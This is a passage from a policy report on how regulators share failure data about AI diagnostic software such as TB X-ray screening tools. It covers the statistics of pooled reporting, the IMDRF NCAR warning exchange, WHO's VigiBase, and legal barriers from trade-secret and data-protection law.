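### What pooling adds

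Pooling reports from several countries helps most with rare failures. For example, a fault might attach one patient's result to another patient's scan once in every 20,000 uses. If five countries each use the software 12,000 times a year, and hospitals notice and report every case, the pooled reports would include three cases a year on average, while each country alone would have fewer than one.

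At a rate of one case per 20,000 uses, a country with 12,000 uses a year can expect 0.6 cases a year. Its chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^12,000, or about 45%, and its chance of two or more is about 12%. The second case matters because a regulator could easily dismiss the first as a clerical slip. All five countries together have 60,000 uses and can expect three cases, which raises the chance of at least one to 95% and the chance of two or more to 80%.

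The result changes greatly if hospitals report only one case in ten:

| Data available to the regulator | Expected reports a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country, every case reported | 0.6 | 45% | 12% |
| Five countries pooled, every case reported | 3 | 95% | 80% |
| One country, one case in ten reported | 0.06 | 6% | 0.2% |
| Five countries pooled, one case in ten reported | 0.3 | 26% | 4% |

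If hospitals report everything, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the five countries receives a report, with or without pooling. Pooling lets the other four learn of it and lets someone connect the cases. Without pooling, the chance that at least one country receives two or more reports is 48%, compared with an 80% chance that the five together do.

Underreporting can cancel this benefit. If only one case in ten is reported, the five countries together have a smaller chance of seeing the fault (26%) than one country with full reporting (45%). Restoring the 95% chance would take 600,000 uses, or 50 countries of the same size instead of five. One in ten is an assumption, since the true reporting rate for AI failures is unknown. But *Evidence-based clinical engineering* identifies voluntary reporting by patients and health workers as a significant cause of underreporting, and the previous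 examples show that people may not recognise an AI failure. For rare faults, better reporting in a few countries could help more than adding dozens of countries that report poorly.

The defects that Ong and colleagues describe also reduce the benefit. If two of the five countries list the software under another name and nobody notices, the pool shrinks to 36,000 uses, and the chance of seeing at least two cases falls from 80% to 54%, even with perfect reporting. Duplicates cause the opposite error, because a regulator may mistake a single mix-up for a pattern if the hospital and the developer both report it.

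Counts of reports also mean little without counts of uses. Three reports from 10,000 scans is ten times the rate of thirty reports from a million scans. Babic and colleagues could not compare the safety of bioMérieux's and DarioHealth's products with that of others, partly because MAUDE does not record how often people use a device. AI developers may be able to supply this figure more easily than makers of syringes or implants if their software logs every image it processes.

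### How a pooled figure can hide one country's problem

Pooling works in the mix-up example because the fault is equally likely everywhere. Accuracy, however, can depend on local patients and equipment. Suppose ten countries use the same software equally often, and it makes errors in 2% of cases in nine of them and 10% in the tenth. The overall error rate is (9 × 2% + 10%) ÷ 10 = 2.8%. A regulator with an alarm set at 5% would see no reason to act, although patients in the tenth country face five times the risk of error faced by patients elsewhere.

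A problem in a smaller country is even easier to miss. If the tenth country accounts for 2% of all uses, the overall rate is 2.16%. The country would have to account for more than 37.5% of uses before the overall rate passed the 5% alarm. Few importing countries are likely to have that large a share, so a regulator that watches only the overall rate will mostly be monitoring the larger markets.

Separate figures for each country solve this problem but may hide differences within the country. The 10% error rate could be the average of 2% among city patients and 18% among an equal number of rural patients. Combining software versions can also hide differences. If a tenth of uses are on an update with a 10% error rate and the rest are on an older version with a 2% rate, the total is again 2.8%, which hides the update's higher error rate.

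But a single site often has too few cases to show whether the software is working well. At a clinic in B with 20 TB patients a year, the software would miss an average of two at A's rate and six at B's. An alarm set at four misses would catch 89% of clinics with B's rate, but it would also go off by chance in 13% of clinics where the software works as well as in A, or six or seven false alarms a year among 50 such clinics. Across ten similar clinics, the averages would be 20 and 60 misses, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce. B's regulator should therefore pool data from clinics that use the same type of X-ray machine and the same software version, and assess a clinic on its own only when it has enough patients.

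Regulators should pool reports of rare faults that are likely to occur wherever the software runs, such as mixed-up patients, lost alerts and crashes. They first need to remove duplicates and match product names and versions. They should keep error rates separate by country, site and version, along with the number of uses and of patients with a confirmed diagnosis. One database can hold both the pooled reports and the separate rates if each record is labelled by country, site and version, because a regulator can add up separate figures but cannot recover B's error rate from a total. B would still need its follow-up tests, because incident reports alone will not provide those rates.

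## How regulators pass warnings to one another

Suppose B's regulator learns from the follow-up tests at ten clinics that the X-ray software missed 60 of 200 people with TB. It can wait for the developer to inform other countries, or it can warn their regulators itself. According to Hansson's *National Competent Authority Report (NCAR) Exchange Programme* (2015), one practical reason to warn them directly is that some manufacturers respond quickly to a serious incident in one country and slowly in others, and regulators who exchange information can catch them.

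Medical device regulators warn one another mainly through the NCAR exchange, which IMDRF runs. They can also use the NCAR form to ask what others know about a device. Under IMDRF's current guidance, *Medical Devices* (2025), the exchange is for significant concerns and possible trends that have not yet led to a recall or another corrective action. Only regulators on IMDRF's Management Committee, its governing body, can take part.

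### Three grounds for a warning

A regulator can send a report about events that have led, or are highly likely to lead, to an unanticipated serious public health threat. The event must have killed or seriously injured someone, or there must be a risk of death or serious injury if it recurs. IMDRF defines a serious public health threat as any event that creates an "imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious illness" and requires prompt medical action. "Unanticipated" means that the developer did not consider the condition in its risk analysis when it designed the device. This can happen when circumstances change later, for instance if people use the device in a new setting or for a purpose the regulator never approved.

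Regulators can also report a trend within one country. The threat must again be serious, and the events must be significantly more frequent than in the manufacturer's file or with similar devices. IMDRF gives the example of a national registry in which an unusual number of patients with metal-on-metal hip implants need a second operation.

Under the last and broadest ground, a regulator may share or request information about an event, a rise in its frequency, major weaknesses in a manufacturer's quality system or a change in a device's regulatory status, as long as the threat is serious and may affect other countries. In one example, a regulator receives more and more reports of blood clots in patients with a particular heart pump, can't find the cause, and asks whether anyone else has seen the same thing.

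Single incidents do not qualify unless they have clear implications for public health. IMDRF's training slides add that even a serious threat may not justify a report if the affected device went to only one hospital or health jurisdiction.

The guidance does not strictly separate early concerns from recalls. In one of its examples, a manufacturer has already carried out a series of corrective actions on one device, which makes a regulator doubt the manufacturer's quality system. A regulator that takes enforcement measures over a critical threat should also tell every participant. For ordinary recalls, regulators can consult IMDRF's *Safety information*, a public web page that links to members' alerts and recall lists.

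### How a report travels

The sender completes the form in English. It has 28 numbered fields, covering the sender, the device, the manufacturer and its local representative, the reason for the report, and any questions with a deadline for answers. The sender may show the manufacturer a draft to check the technical content. There is no fixed time limit for sending a report.

The sender then marks the report confidential or non-confidential. It emails a confidential report only to regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement, because national laws restrict what it may disclose about a company. The exchange's secretariat emails non-confidential reports to all participants. These reports are still not public, and recipients may not release any part of them without the sender's explicit permission.

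One of the participating regulators acts as secretariat for three to five years at a time. It checks reference numbers and attachments but does not edit reports or assess the risk. IMDRF says it may later explore a more secure system than email.

Most confidentiality arrangements are agreements between two regulators, which makes full coverage hard to achieve. The 2025 guidance lists 27 participants, which form 351 pairs. Fewer agreements than that are needed because EU authorities already share incident information among themselves, but a confidential warning can still easily fail to reach a country that uses the device.

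A recipient with questions can write to the sender. It may contact the manufacturer only if the sender agrees, and it should consult the sender before acting at home, so that it does not release confidential data or disrupt an ongoing assessment. In the TB example, if A's regulator learned of the missed cases only from B's report, it would need B's consent even to ask a developer in its own country about them.

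This rule is defensible because a regulator in the middle of an investigation may not want the company to hear about it from abroad, and would probably share less if it could not control how the information was used. But the rule delays the recipient. With X-ray software, a recipient may most urgently need to know which version its own clinics use and at what cut-off, and the developer is the obvious one to ask.

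### From 280 reports a year to about 15

The exchange began in 1999 under the Global Harmonization Task Force, IMDRF's predecessor. Hansson puts the total by 2013 at about 3,500 reports. *Review of the NCAR Exchange Program* (Demade, 2013) gives a rate of about 280 reports a year and lists 29 participants. All 29 answered a survey for a review that had begun in 2012. They wanted to keep the exchange, partly because it told them about devices sold in their own countries, but they complained that reports arrived too late and dealt mainly with corrective actions. Hansson adds that some jurisdictions contributed little and that regulators interpreted the criteria differently.

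IMDRF closed the old exchange on 30 September 2015 and started a new one the next day, with stricter confidentiality rules and a new form. It wanted earlier warnings and "fewer more focussed NCARs".

Regulators exchanged fewer valid reports in the second year of their exchange programme than in the first. Roche (2016), in *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme*, counted 26 reports in roughly the first year, but eight of them, all from the six-month pilot, did not meet the new requirements. By September 2017 regulators had issued 38 reports and exchanged 29, according to Hansson (2017), in *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme*. That makes 18 valid reports in the first year and 11 in the second.

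Much of the fall may be harmless, since the old reports largely concerned corrective actions that regulators could learn about elsewhere. Other causes are more worrying. Roche told IMDRF in March 2016 that a shortage of confidentiality arrangements between regulators was restricting the exchange. In the first year, regulators outside the EU marked 80% of their reports confidential. The relaunch also excluded regulators that had belonged to the old exchange but had no seat on the Management Committee.

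The September 2017 figure appears to be the latest public count, although the guidance requires the secretariat to publish statistics periodically. The secretariat could also count warnings about software, because a sender must state whether the device is software even when it cannot share a confidential report with the secretariat. No such count seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange has ever carried a warning about AI.

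Participation has widened since 2017, but not to the countries where TB is most common. China joined in 2019, according to FDAnews' *China Joins IMDRF Information Exchange Program* (2019). The April 2025 list has the European Commission and 26 countries, including 16 of the 27 EU members. Russia and South Korea sit on the Management Committee but are not on the list, and neither is Switzerland, whose application IMDRF (2025) accepted that March. No African country takes part, and neither do India, Indonesia or the Philippines. If B resembles any of these countries, its regulator can neither send nor receive NCARs.

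### Common codes and a common data set

Incidents are easier to compare when regulators describe them in the same terms. IMDRF maintains codes for this purpose in seven annexes, which cover the problem with the device, the type of investigation, its findings, its conclusion, the patient's symptoms, the effect on the patient's health and the component involved. Anyone can ask IMDRF for a change by 1 September, and a new release follows in March. For the 2024 release, IMDRF (2024) received 123 requests and created 67 new terms or codes.

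With a shared code for, say, false negative results, B's regulator could look for similar reports from Brazil or Canada without translating each one. Reporters still have to choose the same code for the same kind of failure, so IMDRF (2026) has published a guide with worked examples to make their choices more consistent.

The codes describe an incident, but regulators also need to agree on what else to send. In October 2024, after three pilot studies, IMDRF (2024) published the *Common Data Set for Adverse Event Data Exchange Between IMDRF Regulators*, known as N85. *New Technical Document to Facilitate Adverse Event Data Exchange* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2024) explains that N85 builds on an older data set from the Global Harmonization Task Force. A regulator can now attach a file in this format to an NCAR to share data on specific incidents. The attachment adds detail to a warning but does not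 open a separate channel for incidents that fall short of the criteria.

On 1 September 2026, IMDRF (2026) reported in a table how far its 12 members had adopted its documents. These include guidance on unique device identification, a numbering system that helps regulators recognise the same product in different countries.

| Document | Implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
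| Adverse-event codes | Australia, Brazil, Canada, EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, UK, US | China, Russia | None |
| Common data set (N85) | Brazil, Canada, EU, Switzerland, US | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK | China, Russia |
| Unique device identification guidance | Australia, Brazil, China, EU, Singapore, Switzerland, US | Japan, Russia, South Korea, UK | Canada |

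The codes are well established. Pugh and Loh (2026), in *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance*, note that hospitals and other users in Brazil must now enter an IMDRF code in their first report of an incident. The figures for the data set call for more caution because members rate themselves, and "partly implemented" can mean either that a regulator has left out some elements or that it applies the document to fewer products. The EU rates itself as fully implementing N85, although use of its shared vigilance database is not yet mandatory. A high rating means that a regulator follows the document, but not necessarily that it sends data to anyone.

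### Would the missed TB cases qualify?

Suppose that B does have a seat on the Management Committee. Its regulator could then make a good case for a warning.

The trend ground fits best. The manufacturer's file would show that the software misses 10% of cases, and B has found that it misses 30%, far more than chance could explain.

It is less obvious that the threat is "unanticipated", because any developer of diagnostic software knows that the software will miss some cases. But according to IMDRF's training slides, a problem counts as unanticipated if it becomes more frequent or occurs in a different situation. Missed cases at rural clinics with portable X-ray machines could meet both conditions.

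The "imminent" requirement is harder to meet because TB usually worsens over months. B's regulator could cite the three deaths and one of the guidance's own examples, an HIV test used worldwide that can give false negatives, since HIV also takes years to kill. The example differs from B's case in that some countries use the test to screen donated blood and organs, where one false negative can lead to another patient being infected at once. Still, it suggests that IMDRF regards widespread missed diagnoses as a serious threat, so a cluster like B's should qualify.

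A slow decline is harder. Suppose instead that the software works as well in B as in A at first. Five of B's 50 clinics use the same model of X-ray machine, and these machines gradually deteriorate. Over two years, the share of TB cases that the software misses in those clinics rises steadily from 10% to 30%. Each clinic sees 20 people with TB a year, and follow-up tests find every missed case.

| Clinics and period | Misses expected at 10% | Average misses with the decline | Chance of at least that many without a decline |
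|---|---|---|---|
| Five affected clinics, first year | 10 | 15 | 7% |
| Five affected clinics, second year | 10 | 25 | Less than 0.01% |
| All 50 clinics, first year | 100 | 105 | 31% |
| All 50 clinics, second year | 100 | 115 | 7% |

In the first year, B's regulator would have too little evidence to report a trend. In the second year, it would have plenty of evidence if it grouped clinics by X-ray machine, but the national total could still be due to chance. The criteria refer to "national trend analysis". If a regulator took this to mean the national total, it would see no reason to send a warning.

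Even with the right analysis, the regulator might decide that five clinics with worn-out machines are a local matter, like the device in the training slides that went to a single hospital. That would be a mistake if other countries use the same machines with the same software. A request for information would suit this case better than a warning, because B could send one before it knew the cause and ask whether others had seen the software lose accuracy.

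The exchange's criteria allow for slow failures. In one training example, the rate of repeat operations for a hip implant becomes significantly high only about three years after surgery. But a joint registry records repeat operations whether or not anyone suspects the implant. B would need a similar record of missed TB cases, broken down by site. Without one, a report of a slow fall in sensitivity would probably never reach the exchange.

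Software faults that are the same everywhere are much easier to report. The training slides give the example of pacemaker software that does not detect when the battery has run down, a fault in every unit made before a certain date. The regulator can identify the affected devices by their manufacture date, and it warns all participants.

### What the form leaves out

The date of manufacture would help little with the TB software. A recipient would need to know how B's clinics had set up the product, and the form has few places to record that.

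| What a recipient needs to know | Where the form records it |
|---|---|
| Whether its own clinics use the product | Trade name, other trade names if known, and unique device identifier if applicable |
| Software version | A field of its own, but with no instructions specific to software |
| Version of the trained model, if numbered separately | No field |
| Cut-off score | No field |
| Type of clinic and X-ray machine | No field |
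| Number of people tested and cases missed | No field |

The field for other trade names should make it easier to match AI products. The software version field is also useful, but a developer may replace the trained model behind a product without changing the version number that users see. The sender would have to put everything else, including the cut-off in use, in the free-text background field or an attachment. A hurried official might write only that the software "misses cases", and a recipient whose clinics use a different cut-off could not tell whether the warning applied to them.

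IMDRF could easily fix this by adding a short annex for AI products, with fields for the model version, cut-off, equipment and patient numbers. The confidential track could carry this information as readily as the rest of the form.

### HealthAI's network

Some of the countries outside the NCAR exchange have joined a newer group, the Global Regulatory Network. HealthAI, an independent non-profit in Geneva, set it up in 2025 to help countries work together on regulating AI in health. HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists seven members that signed agreements that year: the UK, Vietnam, Singapore, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Zambia. Peru, Rwanda and the Philippines finalised agreements to join in early 2026.

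The network would reach several countries that resemble B, but its legal basis is weaker than its name suggests. HealthAI is not a regulator or an intergovernmental body, and it cannot make a member report a failure or act on a warning. The UK's signatory is its device regulator, the MHRA, but Brazil and Zambia signed through their health ministries, and India through a medical research institute and IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. In those three countries, the body that signed may not be the one that receives incident reports.

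HealthAI had 18 staff in 2025. Its funders include governments, foundations and companies such as Johnson & Johnson, Merck KGaA and Amazon Web Services. A council of funders advises it on strategy and has a non-voting representative on its board. HealthAI can still run a fair warning system, but it should decide in advance how to handle an alert about a funder's product.

HealthAI plans a Global Early Warning System to help members spot emerging risks sooner and coordinate their responses. It will build on a public directory of registered AI health products, which is meant to track the same product across countries. If that works, the directory could solve the matching problem that NCAR recipients face.

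HealthAI's alert system has almost certainly not carried a real alert yet. HealthAI was still developing the infrastructure in 2026 and planned to begin beta tests in the first quarter of 2027. For now, the network offers members training, technical help and contact with one another. Through it, an official in Zambia could email a colleague in London about missed TB cases, but neither would be obliged to do more.

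Brazil, Singapore and the UK belong to both groups, but the NCAR rules prevent them from passing NCAR warnings on to Zambia or India unless the original sender agrees. Information could travel more freely in the other direction. If Zambia told the UK about a cluster of failures, the MHRA could check its own records and, if the threat seemed serious, send an NCAR to ask whether other regulators had seen the same problem.

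### Collecting every report, as medicines regulators do

Both systems depend on someone in one country deciding that a problem is worth telling others about. Medicines regulators also have VigiBase, WHO's database of suspected drug reactions, which collects individual reports before anyone has made that decision. Health workers, patients and companies report to a national centre, which forwards the reports to VigiBase. WHO began the programme behind the database in 1968, after the thalidomide disaster, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs it. Most countries take part, and VigiBase holds tens of millions of reports.

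Countries can report a suspected drug reaction without having to show that the drug caused it or that other countries are at risk. Analysts in Uppsala then search the reports for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected.

Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 mention a certain drug and 5,000 mention liver failure. If the two were unrelated, about 2,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 reports would mention both. If 30 do, the analysts calculate a score called the information component:

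log₂((30 + 0.5) ÷ (10 + 0.5)) ≈ 1.5

A score of zero means the combination is as common as expected, and each extra point means it is roughly twice as common. The added halves keep very small numbers from producing alarmingly high scores. A single report where 0.01 were expected would score 6.6 without them, but scores only about 1.6 with them. A high score is a reason for experts to read the reports, and they may find another explanation, such as publicity that led more people to report.

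A similar database for devices would let B's regulator submit all 60 missed cases without a seat on any committee. If C submitted six cases and D nine, an analyst could connect them even though neither C nor D had enough to justify a warning.

But the method would suit AI less well than it suits drugs. A tablet contains the same active ingredient in every country, but analysts would have to separate reports on X-ray software by version, cut-off and X-ray machine. The score also compares each product with the rest of the database, so if every TB product missed more cases on portable machines, none would stand out. Missed diagnoses may also go unnoticed, whereas drug reactions usually cause symptoms a doctor can see.

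WHO has made a limited start on central reporting for devices. It planned to let manufacturers report incidents and corrective actions from October 2025 through a portal for substandard and falsified medical products. This would give developers one place to report to WHO. Because the new option is for manufacturers, B would still rely on the developer to recognise the missed cases as an incident.

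## Legal and practical barriers to sharing failure data

A shared database or warning system works only if the people who hold records of a failure are allowed to send them abroad. Several laws restrict this, and regulators may have no records of AI failures to send.

### Trade secrets and company files

In its 1974 disclosure rules, the FDA chose to treat foreign governments like any other member of the public, according to a later Federal Register notice. The current rule, which FindLaw reproduces, keeps this default and adds exceptions.

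The FDA may share confidential commercial information, such as unpublished test results, with a foreign regulator only if the regulator states in writing that it has the authority to protect the information and promises not to release it without permission. The FDA also needs a reason to share, usually that the company has agreed in writing or that public health would benefit. For trade secrets about how a company makes its product, the FDA generally needs the company's express written consent.

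The FDA cannot share non-public information with a foreign regulator without that regulator's promise to keep it confidential, according to FDA's *International Arrangements*. The agency calls this promise a confidentiality commitment, and it never obliges either side to share. The FDA makes similar promises in return. In one that covers health technology, it promises to keep the European Commission's information from the public and to tell the Commission promptly if a court or legislature demands that information.

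In 2012, Congress allowed the FDA to share some trade secrets with foreign governments. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA commissioner must first certify that the government can protect them. To share them as a warning of danger, the FDA must also have reasonable grounds to believe that "a drug" could cause serious harm or death. The provision does not mention devices, so it would be little help with X-ray software.

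If A is the United States and B's regulator has no commitment with the FDA, B's officials can read the published incident reports but can't get unpublished trial results for portable X-ray machines. With a commitment, the FDA could send those results if it judged that this would serve public health. The FDA would probably still need the developer's consent to explain how the company trained the model.

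B's simplest workaround is to ask the developer, which is free to disclose its own secrets, and to require an answer as a condition of approval. IMDRF advises regulators to check first whether public information is enough, because agreements can take a long time and some regulators may be unable to make them. It also suggests requiring developers to report any action other regulators take on their products. But a small country has limited leverage, because the developer may prefer to leave its market.

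Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, similarly protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have a confidentiality arrangement. The article does not restrict authorities' existing rights and duties to issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation", but it does not specify whether this phrase covers countries outside the EU.

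The deletion rule could make it harder for importing countries to get evidence from earlier investigations. If a French authority investigated the software in 2029, closed the case and deleted the files, it would have little left to share with B's regulator in 2031.

Developers may also claim trade secrecy too broadly. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) identifies such claims as an obstacle to enforcing the AI Act. The number of TB cases that B's clinics found and the software missed is B's own information, not a secret about how the software works. B's health ministry should still check its purchase contract for a clause that stops it publishing test results.

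### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection. The regulation allows personal data to leave the EU only if the destination's laws protect it adequately, the sender uses approved safeguards such as standard contract clauses, or a specific exception applies.

Much of the evidence about an AI failure is personal data. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, reports of drug reactions include details such as initials, age, weight and medical history. A free-text account may also identify the patient indirectly, for example as the only midwife in a named village. An X-ray file usually contains the patient's name and date of birth, and the hospital can match the image to its records even if those details are removed. In a chat log, people may mention their employer, children and symptoms within a few lines.

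Medicines regulators have already seen what can go wrong. Some companies downloaded full case narratives from EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions, and submitted them to the FDA without removing personal data. The narratives then appeared on two US government websites, according to EMA's *Letter to QPPVs International Transfer of ICSRs from EV and GDPR* (2022). (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.)

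Companies that send drug-safety reports abroad must now prevent anyone from identifying a patient by combining a location with medical details. Oracle's *EMA Regulation updates*, which documents drug-safety software, notes that they may enter "EU" in place of a country code. This protects patients, but an analyst can no longer tell whether ten reports came from ten countries or from one. Losing the country would be a serious problem for monitoring AI systems, because their accuracy can depend on local equipment.

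The GDPR may apply even to data about patients in country B. If a French company stores their X-rays on its servers in France, the GDPR covers what the company does with them, and sending them to B's regulator counts as a data export. The company can do this lawfully, but its lawyers will want to know which GDPR safeguard or exception permits it.

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats medical data as sensitive. Under rules from March 2024, an organisation generally needs a government security assessment to send the sensitive data of 10,000 or more people abroad in a year. For fewer people, it generally needs a certificate or a standard contract. A hospital in Shanghai could therefore use a standard contract to send a foreign developer 60 X-rays on which its AI system missed a finding. If a foreign regulator asked for the same X-rays, the hospital might need permission from the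 Chinese authorities, because the law requires permission before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement body.

The 2024 rules exempt foreign personal data that enters China for processing and then leaves again, provided nobody adds personal data from China or data the state classes as important. B's images on a Chinese developer's server could therefore return to B's clinics without an assessment.

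These laws hinder investigations more than they hinder warnings. B can warn others about a high miss rate without sharing data that could identify a patient, which IMDRF's rules bar from every NCAR anyway, including those on the confidential track. But the developer may need the images to find out why the software missed the cases.

### A working exchange of anonymised reports

VigiBase, WHO's database of drug reactions, shows that regulators can share individual cases despite these laws. EU law requires EMA to make all reports of suspected reactions in the EU promptly available to WHO. According to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*, EMA and the database's managers updated the terms for sharing this data in 2020 to fit EU data protection law, and kept them after reviews that began in 2022 and 2024.

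The database consists mainly of coded fields. *Safety Profile of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, lists the reporter's profession, the date and country, the patient's age and sex, the drug, and the reaction with its seriousness, timing and outcome.

*Direct-acting oral anticoagulants (DOACs) in pregnancy* used these fields to find 60 cases, from 13 countries, of pregnant women who had taken a newer type of blood thinner. Germany supplied 35, while nine countries had only one or two each, far too few for a national regulator to study alone. The cases show that pooling works, but they can't show how often the drugs cause harm because the number of users is unknown.

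Coded fields also leave out the narrative of each case. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that reviewers need the narrative to check a suspected link, because it may describe the patient's history, the order of events and the tests that doctors did. Narratives are not public, so researchers may need to request them separately.

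A similar record for X-ray software could contain the software version, score, cut-off, type of machine, patient's age group and laboratory result. The bigger obstacle may be legal. EMA sends its reports to WHO because a law requires it to, but B's device regulator would have no such obligation.

### Lawsuits, security flaws and small offices

A nurse or hospital manager may keep quiet about a failure for fear that a lawyer will use the report in court. In the US, Part 803 provides that a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and a federal statute keeps hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits unless the reporter knew they were false. The statute does not extend this protection to developers. B could pass a similar law, and injured patients could still use their medical records as evidence.

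Security flaws call for temporary secrecy. If an outsider could change the software's scores over the internet, a detailed public notice would show attackers how before the clinics had installed a fix. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers many digital products but not medical devices, addresses this by restricting disclosure. Under a clause that Hannes Snellman reproduces, an authority may not disclose what another authority told it in confidence without that authority's agreement. The clause still allows authorities to issue warnings and to exchange information with non-EU countries that have confidentiality arrangements.

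Regulators can first share a protective step, such as disconnecting the software from the internet, and publish the details of the failure after the fix. They should set the publication date by when the slowest clinics are likely to have installed the fix, because a rural clinic in one country may install an update months after a hospital in another.

Some importing regulators have too few staff to read what they receive and work out whether a warning matters locally. National Competent Authority Reports (NCARs) must be in English, while a developer's file under the AI Act may be in any official EU language that the member state chooses. Machine translation now solves much of the language problem, but pasting a confidential report into a public translation service discloses it.

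IMDRF gives the example of a regulator with limited resources for surveillance that arranges to receive another regulator's decisions to withdraw unsafe devices sold in both countries. Its staff then decide only whether local conditions call for the same action. This saves a great deal of work, but it covers only failures that someone else has already investigated, so someone would still have to report the cases missed in the regulator's own country.

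### Who holds the logs

A hospital has the pieces of a syringe that breaks, but the evidence of a software failure may be scattered. If X-ray software misses a case, the image and score may be on the developer's server, the cut-off for that score in the clinic's settings, and the laboratory result in a paper register at the district hospital. The importing country's regulator may have none of these records, and so have nothing to share even if every law permitted it.

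The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically in logs. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the developer and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. These duties begin with the other high-risk rules, in 2027 or 2028.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs from TB screening software. If a doctor finds advanced disease in a woman eight months after the software cleared her X-ray, the clinic may already have deleted the log. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so a developer of TB software should choose a longer one.

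EU authorities will have considerable powers to obtain evidence about high-risk systems:

| Evidence | What an EU authority can demand |
|---|---|
| Logs | Access on a reasoned request, if the developer controls them |
| Documentation and the data used for training, validation and testing | Full access where its tasks require it, remotely if appropriate |
| Source code | Access only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient |
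| Information about an underlying general-purpose model | If the authority cannot obtain it, the AI Office can enforce access and must supply what is relevant within 30 days |

The AI Office can also order a company whose system it directly supervises to explain how the system works and to keep relevant data.

B's regulator has these powers only if B's own law provides them. It could ask the French authority to request the logs, but Article 78 limits that authority to data it strictly needs to assess risk and use its powers under the Act. Logs from clinics in B might qualify if the same fault could affect patients in France. Otherwise, the authority may struggle to justify requesting them.

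B can avoid most of these problems by setting conditions before it buys. The approval or the purchase contract could require the developer to keep logs for at least two years, record the version, score, cut-off and machine for every image, and hand over a copy on request. The clinics should also keep the X-rays and link each one to any later laboratory result, because a log records only what the software did, not whether the patient had TB.

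### Sharing results instead of records

B's regulator does not have to export a single X-ray to tell other countries something useful. The simplest option is a table of totals. Suppose the ten clinics that did follow-up tests screened 10,000 people with a cut-off of 50, and the programme then worked out what lower cut-offs would have done:

| Cut-off | TB cases missed, out of 200 | People sent for a laboratory test |
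|---|---|---|
| 50 (in use) | 60 (30%) | 1,120 |
| 40 | 35 (17.5%) | 1,635 |
| 30 | 20 (10%) | 2,480 |

Regulators in C could see that B would need a cut-off of 30 to match A's trial results, and that this would more than double the number of laboratory tests. But they could not check the 60 missed X-rays to see whether the images were blurred or the disease looked unusual. B would also have to combine very small groups, because neighbours might recognise the only patient with HIV at a village clinic.

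Aggregated data is often enough to find a problem. *Severe drug-associated anaphylaxis*, a study of dangerous allergic reactions, used individual EU reports that are not public, but according to its data statement, researchers can run the same analysis on public aggregated data.

Totals can mislead, though, when countries differ in more than one way. Suppose B misses 60 of 200 cases, C misses 34 and D misses 29, also out of 200 each. The software appears to have a problem in B. The three countries could then agree on one analysis that separates portable from fixed X-ray machines, run it on their own records and exchange only the results:

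| Country | Missed with portable machines | Missed with fixed machines |
|---|---|---|
| B | 60 of 200 | None in use |
| C | 22 of 80 | 12 of 120 |
| D | 14 of 50 | 15 of 150 |
| All three | 96 of 330 (29%) | 27 of 270 (10%) |

The miss rate is similar on portable machines everywhere, so the problem probably isn't specific to B. The EMA already uses this approach for medicines through DARWIN EU, a network in which hospitals and other data holders run an analysis locally and return only the results. The method requires records in the same format and staff who can run the analysis. Outsiders also can't easily spot a mistake, such as a clinic recording its portable machine as a fixed one.

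B could build a standard test set of X-rays from 200 people with confirmed TB and 800 without it, keep it on its own computer and run each new version of the software on it. If a new version misses 30% of such TB cases, the test would usually give a figure between 24% and 36%. Because the images stay the same, B could also see which patients an update would miss. C could use B's result without receiving any images.

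But the test set would not reveal that five clinics' machines had deteriorated, because its images predate the decline. It also loses its value if the developer trains the software on those images.

A public notice reaches the most people. B could announce that one version of the software misses about 30% of TB cases at clinics with portable machines, and advise others to check their cut-offs. A clinic in C could act on this the same day. The notice would give other regulators less detail than the full analysis, and B would have to be confident enough in its figures to defend them against the developer.

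B should start with the table of totals, which it can make from its own TB programme's records. It could share the table with a few regulators while checking the figures, then publish it. The joint analysis is worth the extra work once a second country reports a similar problem.

### How much should stay confidential

Regulators are likely to share doubts earlier if they don't have to defend them in public. Early signs are often wrong. For example, B's clinics would raise a handful of false alarms each year by chance. If a clinic reacted to a public false alarm by switching the software off for three months, about five people with TB would visit during that time, and the software would have flagged four or five of them.

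An unfounded warning can ruin a small company. A developer that expects every question to become public may tell regulators only what the law requires.

Confidential sharing excludes regulators, researchers and patients who could use the information. India and the Philippines do not take part in the NCAR exchange, so a confidential warning about TB software would not reach two of the countries that need it most. Under its EudraVigilance access policy, EMA gives research extracts only to academic institutions in the European Economic Area, so a university in B could not obtain one. A patient whose X-ray was read as clear last month would not know to ask for another test if she never learned that the software was unreliable.

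Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how valuable the exchanges are. FDA's *CDRH International Harmonization Annual Assessment for FY2025* leaves out some details of the device centre's work because of confidentiality between regulators.

The case for confidentiality is strongest in the first weeks, when the facts are uncertain, and weakens as the evidence improves, which supports a time limit. The U.S. Code already has one for certain drug information that foreign governments give the FDA in confidence. If the agreement sets no date, the special protection lasts at most 36 months, although other legal protections may continue.

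A 90-day period would make more sense for device warnings. The regulator that sent the warning could extend the period by giving a reason, such as an unfixed security flaw. Otherwise, it would publish a short notice without company secrets or patient details. If B warned other regulators on 1 March 2027, clinics in India and the Philippines could read about the missed cases by 30 May.

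## Relying on another country's approval

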